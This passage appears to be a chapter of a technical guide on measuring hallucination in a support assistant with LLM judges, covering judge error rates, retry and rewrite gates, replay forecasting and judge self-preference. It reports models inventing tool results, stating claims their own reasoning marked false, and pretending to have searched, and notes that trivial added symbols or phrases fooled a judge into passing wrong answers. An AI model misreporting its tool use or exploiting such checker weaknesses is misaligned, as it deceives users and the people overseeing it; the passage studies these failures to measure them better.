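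Kim and colleagues saw a drop of this kind on a set of citations written by old versions of ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the bad citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer papers and more often got a detail of a real paper wrong. Every checker they tried on these citations did worse on GPT-4's. If the hypothetical judge's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.58 after a model upgrade, the flag rate would drop from 12.5% to 10.3% even though the true rate was still 10%.

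**Retrieval** gives the assistant less reason to invent a policy, so a larger share of its remaining errors come from the pages it finds. It may repeat an outdated page, use a page about the wrong product, or drop a condition when it paraphrases. A judge that reads only the same pages will probably miss the first two kinds of error. But retrieval may also give the judge new evidence that helps it recognise unsupported claims, so the judge's sensitivity could rise or fall. Retrieval may not improve the answers either, and Ren found that adding guideline passages made the small model in the Zanzibar assistant no better on average.

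**Instructions to abstain** make the assistant say it doesn't know in some cases where it would have guessed. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 4% because the assistant now declines in 1,200 cases, half of which would have been hallucinations. If the judge passes every abstention, the flag rate is 7.4%. If it flags a fifth of them as unsupported claims, the flag rate is 9.8%, which hides most of the improvement. In both cases, 600 customers who would have had a correct answer no longer get one.

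Abstentions can also make answers look more accurate than they are. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, gave four models facts from a live database search before asking about the formation energies of materials, but the search found usable facts for under a quarter of the materials. With the search, the share of answers from which a program could extract no value rose from 8% to 56%. About a third of the extracted values were wrong with or without the search. If the error rate had been calculated as a share of all answers, it would have halved, from 29% to 15%.

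**Required citations** let the judge open the cited page instead of searching for support, which should make missing support easier to notice. The remaining hallucinations include citations to real pages that don't say what the assistant claims. Citations also give the judge more to check. If it wrongly flags 1% of the sound items it checks, adding two citations to responses with five claims raises the share of sound responses it flags from 4.9% to 6.8%. At a true rate of 4%, the flag rate would be 9.7% instead of about 8%, so the mitigation would appear to have failed.

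**Deterministic lookups** take dates and prices out of the model's hands. Those are among the easiest errors for a judge with the order record to find, so its sensitivity to the remaining errors is likely to fall. The remaining errors often arise where the lookup doesn't apply:

- The model may skip the lookup. In tests of an assistant for power-grid studies, *Grid-Mind* (*Grid-Mind* (2026)) reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave a capacity of about 127 MW without running the solver, which puts the limit at 3.9 MW. The system's last check searches for numbers in a few fixed formats, so an invented number in another format could get past it.
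- The request may fall outside the rules. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that restricts a model to a company's approved business metrics and validates every database query before running it. The enforced filters and access rules held even under deliberate attack, but the model still occasionally made up a plausible metric that nobody had defined.
- A correct input doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. When Polat and colleagues checked only the chemical facts that an answer relied on, accuracy on calculations and comparisons using those facts went from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be chance. When they also checked the final result, accuracy rose to 90%. In the same way, the support assistant can take the right delivery date from the order record and still get the return deadline wrong.

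Lookups also produce false alarms when the reference follows a different convention than the answer. Polat and colleagues' checker relied on a single database of computed values and flagged 116 band gaps (an electronic property of materials) as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The invented company would have the same problem if its program counted the return window from the order date and the assistant counted it from delivery.

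### Published before-and-after results

Masimov and colleagues ran their cardiology checker on the same answers with four search methods, so the true rate could not have changed.

| Search method | Claims flagged | Real hallucinations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Single recommendations, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
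| Single recommendations, right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

The fourth method produced 9% more flags than the first and caught 24% more hallucinations. On a dashboard, this improvement in the checker would look like a decline in answer quality. The fourth method also caught six more hallucinations than the second with the same number of flags. These differences are modest, and many of the flagged claims repeated one another, so the ranking of the four methods is less certain than the general point.

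Data from working products are harder to interpret because the tests change along with the system. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed a company's internal marketing assistant through 38 test runs and more than 20 releases over four weeks. Evidence coverage, the share of answers requiring retrieved information that showed evidence for it, fell so low in two early versions that the quality gate rejected them. Without this measure, the gate would have released both. But the measure counts an answer that presents evidence even if the evidence doesn't support the answer. The number of test scenarios also grew from 59 to 133. The task success rate fell as the scenarios got harder, so the raw trend would make later versions look worse than they were.

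*K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that about 21.9% of 2,265 responses from a financial service that already used retrieval contained a hallucination. Human assessors read the responses, and the estimate was extrapolated from 224 confirmed cases. There is no figure from before the service added retrieval, so the estimate doesn't show how much retrieval helped, only that many errors can remain.

### Crediting each layer

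If a company compares the flag rate from the week before a mitigation launches with the rate from the week after, it can mistake a change in customers' questions for the effect of the mitigation. A fairer method is to leave the mitigation off for a random share of conversations and compare the two groups over the same period.

Suppose the company switches the lookups off for 10% of conversations. About 1,000 responses a week will have a flag rate of 8.0%, compared with 5.75% for the other 9,000. If responses are independent, the difference of 2.25 points has a margin of error of about 1.7 points after one week and 0.9 after four. The company should assign whole conversations, so that a customer doesn't switch between versions halfway through. Because the lookups may have changed the judge's error rates, it should also label responses from both groups, without telling the labellers which group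 each response came from.

As a result of the test, about 30 more responses to customers each week will contain a hallucination. The company can reduce that number by first testing a change offline. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes running each candidate fix on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and moving it to an online experiment only if the improvement is statistically significant. Such a set is safe and cheap to use but contains only the kinds of question that someone thought to include.

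When several mitigations run together, the reduction in hallucinations credited to each one depends on which others are running. The company could see this by measuring the true hallucination rate for every combination of its two mitigations.

| | Lookups off | Lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Old search | 10% | 3% |
| Better search | 4% | 1% |

The company added better search first, which cut the flag rate by 6 points, and then the lookups, which cut it by 3 more. If it had added the lookups first, they would have cut the rate by 7 points and better search by only 2. The order matters because either layer can prevent some of the same errors. To decide whether a layer is still worth its cost, the company needs to know how much the flag rate would rise if it removed only that layer, which is 3 points for the lookups and 2 for better search.

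The effect of adding mitigations is hard to measure once few flags remain. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested layers of protection in a system that rewrites résumés. Its detectors found 62 problems without any protection and none after the developers added grounding instructions to the prompt. They found three, two and four problems in three versions with further layers. The paper attributes this increase mainly to the sensitivity of one detector.

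### Retrying until a response passes

A gate can also have the assistant write a new response whenever the judge flags the last one. Suppose the company does this with no other mitigation, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of containing a hallucination. An attempt passes with probability

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.02 + 0.855 = 0.875.

The first term is the chance that an attempt is hallucinated and passes. For the customer to receive a hallucination on the second attempt, the judge has to flag the first one, which has a probability of 0.125, and then miss a hallucination in the second. Adding up all possible numbers of attempts gives

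0.02 × (1 + 0.125 + 0.125² + …) = 0.02 / 0.875 = 2.3%.

The gate removed more than three-quarters of the hallucinations, with an average of 1.14 attempts per response. But customers receive only responses that the judge has passed, so a chart of its verdicts on delivered responses shows a flag rate of 0%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives exact laws for the errors and costs that remain when a system retries with an imperfect checker.

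The 2.3% assumes that attempts are independent, and often they won't be. If the help page is outdated, for example, the assistant will give the wrong refund window every time. In the extreme case, the assistant always hallucinates on 1,000 of the week's questions and never on the other 9,000. If the judge's verdicts still vary independently, each retry on those 1,000 questions gives the same error another 20% chance of getting past the judge.

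| Gate | Responses delivered | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Block flagged responses | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Retry without limit, independent attempts | 10,000 | 229 | 2.3% |
| Up to three attempts, same questions always fail | 9,487 | 488 | 5.1% |
| Retry without limit, same questions always fail | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the last row, the gate only adds delay, and the judge still flags no hallucinations. Allowing only two or three attempts before handing over to a colleague prevents the worst cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) similarly argues that when a model writes code until it passes a set of tests, more attempts cannot help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that happen to pass, and the best number of attempts is often low.

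Retrying also selects for errors the judge misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a model checking maths answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. In another experiment it reviews, adding a single symbol or a generic opening phrase made Llama-3-70B, an old model, accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, while a stronger model accepted 6.0%. A developer who repeatedly edits the assistant's prompt to reduce retries could end up with answers worded in a way the judge tends to accept, but no more accurate than before.

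### Rewriting flagged claims

A gate can rewrite only the flagged claims instead of regenerating the whole answer. Polat and colleagues built such a loop for chemistry. A program extracts a claim, such as a molecular formula, and looks it up in a database. If the claim doesn't match the database, the program gives the model the correct value and prompts it for a new answer. Across four models, the share of stated formulas that were wrong fell from 22% to 4%.

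They describe the effect with an identity. Let e₀ be the error rate before correction, r_d the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and r_p the share of those that the rewrite corrects. Let φ be the share of correct claims that the checker wrongly flags, and ρ the share of those that the rewrite turns into errors. The error rate afterwards is

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ.

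The first term counts wrong claims that stay wrong, either because the checker missed them or because the rewrite failed. The second counts correct claims that a needless rewrite made wrong. For molecular formulas, the measured values were e₀ = 0.22, r_d = 0.82 and r_p = 0.97. Rewrites made almost no correct claims wrong, so the identity predicts 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

Rewriting corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors on every type of claim, but the share of errors flagged ranged from 19% to 94%, so detection limited the benefit. A second detector, which flagged answers that varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly, raised detection of wrong formation energies from 19% to about 94% where a program could read the values, but the error rate did not fall. The detector couldn't supply the correct value, so only 46% of the rewritten answers were right. With one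 model, it also flagged 94% of the answers that were already correct.

The second term matters more as other mitigations lower the error rate. Suppose the invented company's rewrites fix 90% of the hallucinated responses that the judge flags and break 10% of the sound ones.

| True rate before rewriting | Hallucinations left | Hallucinations added | True rate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.80% | 0.45% | 3.25% |
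| 4% | 1.12% | 0.48% | 1.60% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.50% | 0.64% |

Below a true rate of about 0.7%, rewriting makes the responses worse on balance, so a gate that helped when the company installed it can become harmful as the assistant improves.

The 10% is optimistic compared with the cardiology study, where rewriting turned 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged into errors. At that rate, the invented company's break-even point would be about 1.4%. Polat and colleagues saw slight harm from correcting two leading models' answers to questions about physical constants. Both models got all 35 constants right at first, then fell to 97% and 94% after correction, although with so few constants these changes could be due to chance. Every answer that became wrong had been falsely flagged. Updating an outdated reference value removed the harm,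 which suggests that a company should check its reference data before it adjusts the judge's threshold.

### Judges that have seen earlier repairs

In a rewriting loop, the judge's context may contain its own earlier verdicts and the repairs that followed. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether this changes what a judge flags. Three open models checked worked maths solutions that people had confirmed were correct. For some checks, the model's context already included a completed audit and repair of a different solution, and for others it included an unrelated exchange of similar length.

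After the audit and repair, the models' false alarm rate fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. The models also caught slightly fewer real errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that the threshold for flagging an error had shifted. They found no detectable improvement in the models' ability to tell errors from correct output, though their test could have missed a small improvement.

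The leniency helped in this experiment. One researcher read 50 of the original false alarms from one model and judged 41 (82%) to be simply wrong, while 8 reflected a strict but defensible reading. With the main prompt wording, the false alarm rate fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 percentage points for the three models, while the detection rate for real errors fell by only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and six of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The trade-off is even better when errors are rare. With the second model's changes, a feature with 100 hallucinations in 10,000 outputs would have about 350 fewer false alarms and two more misses.

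The effect may not carry over to every judge. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, false alarms still fell by a little over one point, but balanced accuracy didn't rise. A fourth model, which they had excluded because its verdicts hardly changed when it was told to be strict or lenient, raised more false alarms after seeing a repair.

A shift in the judge's error rates distorts the chart even when it makes the judge more accurate overall. If the hypothetical judge's false-positive rate fell from 5% to 4% and its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.79, the flag rate at a true rate of 4% would fall from 8.0% to 7.0%. The old correction would then give an estimated true rate of 2.7% instead of 4%. The simplest precaution is to start every verdict in a fresh context. If the company prefers the more lenient judge, it should treat the added context as part of the judge version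 and measure its error rates again.

### Logging both sides of the gate

The company needs the flag rate on first attempts to track the assistant's performance, and the true hallucination rate among delivered responses to know what customers receive. If it logs only delivered responses, the judge's flag rate will be zero whether the assistant hallucinates in 1% of first attempts or 30%. Logging only first attempts wouldn't show whether the gate works.

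Pooling all attempts is misleading too, because difficult questions get more attempts. In the extreme case where the same 1,000 questions always fail, the flag rate is 12.5% on first attempts but 31% across all attempts. Measuring second attempts separately is still useful, because the judge will flag 12.5% of them if attempts are independent but 53% if the same questions always fail. A rate that high is a sign that retrying mostly gives the same errors another chance to go undetected.

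The true error rate after the gate has to be measured with something other than the judge that operates the gate. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error, but they counted errors only among claims that the checker still rejected. They projected about 452 more wrong claims among those it accepted. If each of these were in a different answer, they would affect 24% of the 1,920 answers. The real share is probably lower, since errors cluster and the estimate of 452 is very uncertain, but it could easily be several times 1.7%.

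Polat and colleagues scored answers directly against reference databases for this reason, and still had to correct a misleading result. Their correction loop first appeared to raise accuracy on physical constants from 84% to 99%. When they read the flagged answers, they found that about 23 of the 29 original errors were correct values in a notation that their program misread. The loop had only made the models restate those values in a format the program could read. Once they fixed the program, the loop raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.7%.

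A second judge is cheap to add but may miss the same hallucinations as the first, as earlier tests of judge panels found. Suppose the company uses a second judge with the same error rates as the first to check the 10,000 responses from its retry loop, 229 of which contain a hallucination. If the two judges' errors are independent, the second will flag 6.7% of the responses. If it misses three-quarters of those hallucinations, it will flag 5.5%, barely above the 5% it would flag if there were no hallucinations.

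Different kinds of check are less likely to miss the same problems. In Maiorano's study, a model judge and the automatic gate agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.13), largely because they detected different problems. The gate caught slow responses and misrouted requests, which the judge couldn't detect from the text, while the judge caught poor content that the gate had passed. For the support assistant, a program that compares the dates and prices in delivered responses with the order record would catch some of the hallucinations the judge misses, provided the assistant doesn't use the same program to write them. Human labellers can check for the rest. In a random sample of 600 delivered responses, they would find about 14 hallucinations, which gives an interval of 1.4% to 3.9% for a hallucination rate that is zero according to the judge.

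## Comparing prompt versions and model providers

Suppose the invented company has rewritten the support assistant's prompt to reduce hallucinations. Before launching the new prompt, it can pick 2,000 stored conversations at random, take one customer message from each along with everything before it, and have the assistant answer under both the old and new prompts. The same judge then evaluates both sets of responses.

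### Two prompts on the same inputs

The invented results are as follows.

| | New prompt flagged | New prompt passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt flagged | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Old prompt passed | 40 | 1,710 | 1,750 |
| Total | 220 | 1,780 | 2,000 |

The flag rate falls from 12.5% to 11.0%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. On 1,890 inputs the judge gave both prompts the same verdict, which doesn't help to choose between them. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other 110. If the two prompts had the same flag rate in the long run, each of those 110 inputs would be equally likely to count against either one. The test statistic is

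(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2,

and chance alone would produce a value this large only about 0.4% of the time.

With b = 70, c = 40 and n = 2,000, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 1.0 point. If the company had given each prompt its own random sample of 2,000 inputs, the margin would have been 2.0 points, and it could not have ruled out chance. It would have needed nearly four times as many inputs to match the paired test.

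If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of responses, the company can divide the difference in flag rates by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), as it did for mitigations. This gives a true difference of 1.5 / 0.75 = 2.0 points.

With true rates of 10% and 8%, the old prompt produces 200 hallucinated responses and the new one produces 160. The judge catches 160 of the old prompt's hallucinations and 128 of the new one's, and it raises 90 false alarms for the old prompt and 92 for the new one. The false alarms nearly cancel, but the judge misses more of the old prompt's hallucinations, so a true difference of 40 responses becomes a difference of 30 flags.

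Fiedler derives the variance of this estimate. Writing D for the flag difference, it is

(variance of the paired differences) / (n × J²) + D² × [Se(1 − Se)/n_H + Sp(1 − Sp)/n_S] / J⁴.

With the earlier calibration set of 100 hallucinated and 500 sound responses, the second term is only about 2% of the total, and the margin is 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a single corrected rate.

A new prompt can also change the judge's error rates. If it made the answers plainer and cut the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 3.3%, the flag rate would fall by the same 1.5 points with no change in hallucinations. Labelling some of the responses from each prompt would show whether the error rates had changed.

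Trying many prompts also raises the risk of a false positive. If the company tests ten rewrites that don't change the hallucination rate, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significantly better than the old prompt. The company should rerun the winning prompt on new inputs before trusting the result.

### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI published the largest test of replay so far in June 2026, under the name Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut off recent conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had the next model write the reply. GPT-5 Thinking graders with fixed prompts labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies flagged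 as their forecast, and checked it after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

The test covers specific misbehaviours, such as hateful content and false claims about tools, rather than hallucination in general. Even its "fabricated facts" category counts only statements that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue. The same graders produced the forecasts and the results, so a match shows only that replay predicts the flag rate, and the flags themselves could still be wrong.

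Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), including all four that came with GPT-5.4. A set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models gave the right direction for 7 (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times, little better than guessing.

The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the categories closest to hallucination, along with the largest forecasting error. The researchers froze these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

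| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| States something its reasoning indicated was false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that invented tool results would triple, but it underestimated the rate of the calculator behaviour by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate on average, because many rates barely changed. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

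To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real traffic had to come from the replay environment. Any gap between replays on GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.2's conversations had to come from a change in what users were asking. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay and production sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed.

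The support assistant would have a similar problem with its order lookups. By the time the company replays a question about a late parcel, the parcel may have arrived, and the assistant's answer will change for a reason unrelated to the prompt. The replay has to return the order record as it stood when the customer asked. For coding agents, whose tools can change files and send requests, Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the tools' responses. They used a second model to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, and at first it mistook the simulated run for a real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

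The company should also replay the old prompt, instead of comparing the new prompt's replay with logged responses, so that faults in the replay affect both versions. Anyone who compared the forecast of 127 false statements for GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 268 would have expected the rate to halve, but it rose by a fifth.

Outside auditors don't have a company's logs, but they can replay public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. They were much less accurate in six categories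 that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and concealed uncertainty, which are the behaviours that most resemble hallucination.

### Equal models with unequal flag rates

The company can use the same replay to compare its current model with another provider's, but it is then harder to assume that the judge has the same error rates on both models' responses. Suppose both models hallucinate in 4% of responses and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on each, but its specificity is 0.97 on the first model's responses and 0.93 on the second's.

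| | True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Second model | 4% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 9.9% |

On 2,000 paired inputs, this difference would be highly significant under McNemar's test. The judge does flag the second model more often, even though that model doesn't hallucinate more.

Length alone could cause a gap like this. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, independently of one another, its specificity is 0.97 on responses with three claims and 0.93 on responses with seven. Citations also give the judge more to check, although earlier tests found that invented ones can lead it to pass a false claim. Models also differ in how subtle their errors are. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that a detector ranked a hallucinated response above a sound one 86% to 93% of the time across six models. The detector's training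 data included examples from all six.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour responses from the model it runs on, or from other models by the same developer. Checking whether a judge rates these models above others can't separate favouritism from a real difference in quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided the problem by keeping the judged model fixed and changing the judge. They had four families of older open models judge one another in pairs, 9,312 times. The judge from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while judges from the other three families gave them only 42.1%. The Yi judge's scores alone didn't reveal this bias, because it gave the other families almost the same support as its own. Measured by changing the judge, every family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge.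 Much of this boost seems to come from familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for that shrank the effect by 61%.

These judges were choosing between two answers, where favouritism is stronger than in yes-or-no verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied verdicts that a program could check. It compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it passed failed answers from unrelated models. On instruction-following tasks, the ratio of the first rate to the second was between 0.98 and 1.47 for twelve judges, and only two were clearly above 1. On coding tasks, eight of the twelve were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall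 accuracy doesn't rule out favouritism. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A hallucination judge that passes its own failures has lower sensitivity on its own family's responses. Suppose it misses 20% of other providers' hallucinations and 30% of its own family's. If 4% of responses in both groups contain hallucinations, this lowers its own family's flag rate by only 0.4 points, while a two-point difference in specificity changes the flag rate by 1.9 points. When hallucinations are rare, the company should therefore worry more about unequal false alarm rates than about unequal miss rates.

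Hiding the provider's name from the judge is easy, but it may do little to stop the judge favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, whether or not it saw the names. Hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged without labels, which seems to conflict with the first study. But those models were judging sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, which have no writing style. Both results would make sense if judges respond to familiar wording. Labels can still bias scores, because in the second study labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score regardless of who had made it. The company should remove the names but not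 assume that the comparison is then fair.

### A statistical model of judge bias

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a way to measure several of these biases at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a regression that predicts each verdict from who gave it and what they were judging. For yes-or-no verdicts, it would take a form like

log-odds of a flag = baseline + judge + model + (judge × model) + length.

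The judge term measures how strict each judge is overall, and the model term measures how often the judges as a group flag each model. The combined term measures whether a judge is unusually strict or lenient towards a particular model, so self-preference appears there.

An invented example with two providers, each of which also supplies a judge, shows how this works in percentage points.

| | Flags on model X | Flags on model Y |
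|---|---|---|
| Judge from X's provider | 6% | 9% |
| Judge from Y's provider | 9% | 8% |

Each judge appears to be biased towards its own provider's model by one percentage point. Averaged over both judges, the hallucination rates are 7.5% for X and 8.5% for Y. If the judges differed only in strictness, X's judge would give X a rate of 7% and Y's judge would give Y a rate of 9%. The observed rates are 6% and 8%. Averaging removes the bias here only because it is the same size in both judges.

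The regression can't show which judge is right, so the company should include human labellers as another judge and treat them as the reference. Longer answers contain more errors, so a positive length term is evidence of bias only if it is larger for the model judges than for the human labellers.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data. In their self-preference example, each judge seemed to favour its own model, but the intervals overlapped and they recommend collecting more data. A later version of the work, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also relies on simulated examples, so neither version shows how well the method works on a real hallucination judge.

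### Sharing one calibration set

Using the current model's labels to correct the new provider's flag rate can widen a false gap between the two models. The company already has those labels, so it would save money by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from them and applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models. The invented models above both have a true rate of 4%, but their flag rates are 6.1% and 9.9%. With a shared sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95, the corrected rates would be 1.4% and 6.6%, which widens the gap from 3.8 points to 5.1.

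If θ is a model's true rate, the error in its corrected rate is

[θ × (its sensitivity − shared sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (its specificity − shared specificity)] / J,

where J comes from the shared values. Here the specificities are two points above and two points below the shared one, which shifts the corrected rates by 2.6 points in opposite directions. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so it magnifies the same mismatch more.

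In May 2026, Fiedler tested this on two older models answering maths and biology questions. Qwen 2.5 7B stood in for the current model, which has existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B stood in for the challenger, which has none. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

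| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared labels | Separate labels, Rogan-Gladen | Separate labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

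With shared labels, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one in all four rows, and every interval excluded the true difference. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge Gemma 4 31B also accepted 74.6% of the older Gemma model's correct answers, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's. A judge evidently doesn't always favour models from its own family, and a judge from a neutral provider can still accept two models' correct answers at very different rates.

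PPI++, which starts from the rate measured by human labels and refines it with the judge, did best overall. It divided its labels between the two models and used no more in total than the shared design, while Rogan-Gladen with separate labels used twice as many. But PPI++ still exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology, where the judges barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

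Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, plus the difference between the two with an interval. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a confident but false lead for Qwen. When two models are nearly tied, a small difference in J is therefore not enough to justify using a shared correction.

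### Abstentions and length

Even a perfect judge can produce a misleading ranking if one provider's model declines to answer more often. In OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results, described earlier, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got 75% of the questions wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. If a correct answer earns one point, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points.

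*KGHaluBench* (2026) found the same pattern in two models that each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 30.0% of them and Gemma-2-9B on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

For a product, the company also has to count the customers who got no help. Suppose it compares two hypothetical providers on 2,000 inputs, and every label is correct.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
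|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 1,340 | 1,880 |
| Contains a hallucination | 60 | 80 |
| Declines to answer | 600 | 40 |
| Hallucinations as a share of all responses | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Hallucinations as a share of attempted answers | 4.3% | 4.1% |

Provider A has the lower hallucination rate on the dashboard, with 20 fewer hallucinations than the other provider, but it also gives 540 fewer useful answers. Dividing hallucinations by attempted answers gives the two providers about the same rate. A model can still lower that rate by declining difficult questions, so the company should also compare the providers on the inputs that both answered.

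Google's FACTS benchmark, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, fails any response that doesn't address the user's request, so a model can't win with evasive answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), this rule lowered scores by 1% to 5%. But it also groups unhelpful answers with false ones. A support team would want them separate, because a customer who gets no answer can ask a colleague, while one who gets a wrong deadline may miss the real one.

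The number of claims per response also distorts rankings. Suppose two models each get 1% of their claims wrong, and the judge catches 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If the errors are independent, the judge flags 5.3% of responses from the model that makes three claims per response and 11.9% from the one that makes seven. Part of that gap is real, since a customer who reads seven claims is more likely to come across a wrong one. The rest comes from false alarms. Reporting the error rate per claim and the number of claims per response alongside the response-level rate lets readers see how much of the gap is due to length.

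### A protocol for comparing providers

A fair comparison for the support assistant could run as follows.

1. **Draw fresh inputs.** The company takes a random sample of stored inputs that nobody has used to write or tune a prompt. The existing prompt was probably tuned to the current model, so each new provider's model should get similar tuning on a separate set.
2. **Fix the context and tools.** Every model receives the same retrieved pages and the same order records. In longer conversations, the current model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, which may give it an advantage, so the company should also look at opening questions separately.
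3. **Judge everything together.** The company removes the providers' names, mixes the responses and judges them all over the same few days with one judge version, so that drift in the judge affects every provider alike.
4. **Use several judge families.** At least one judge should come from a developer that isn't being compared. The company should look at each judge's ranking before averaging them.
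5. **Label each provider separately.** People label flagged and passed responses from every provider without knowing which one wrote them. These labels give a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model.
6. **Report useful answers beside errors.** The report gives the share of correct and useful answers, hallucinations and abstentions, the number of claims per response, and the paired differences with their intervals.

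The fourth step requires judges from different companies. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four laboratories on WildChat prompts, they used an OpenAI judge and acknowledged that the judge might be "marking its own homework". A second OpenAI judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but both judges could favor OpenAI's models. A ranking from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, was a better check, and it agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs that appeared in both rankings. *FACTS* averages scores from Google and OpenAI judges because a judge may favor its own company's models. Its earlier judges rated their own models' outputs 3.23% higher on average. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the current pair of judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

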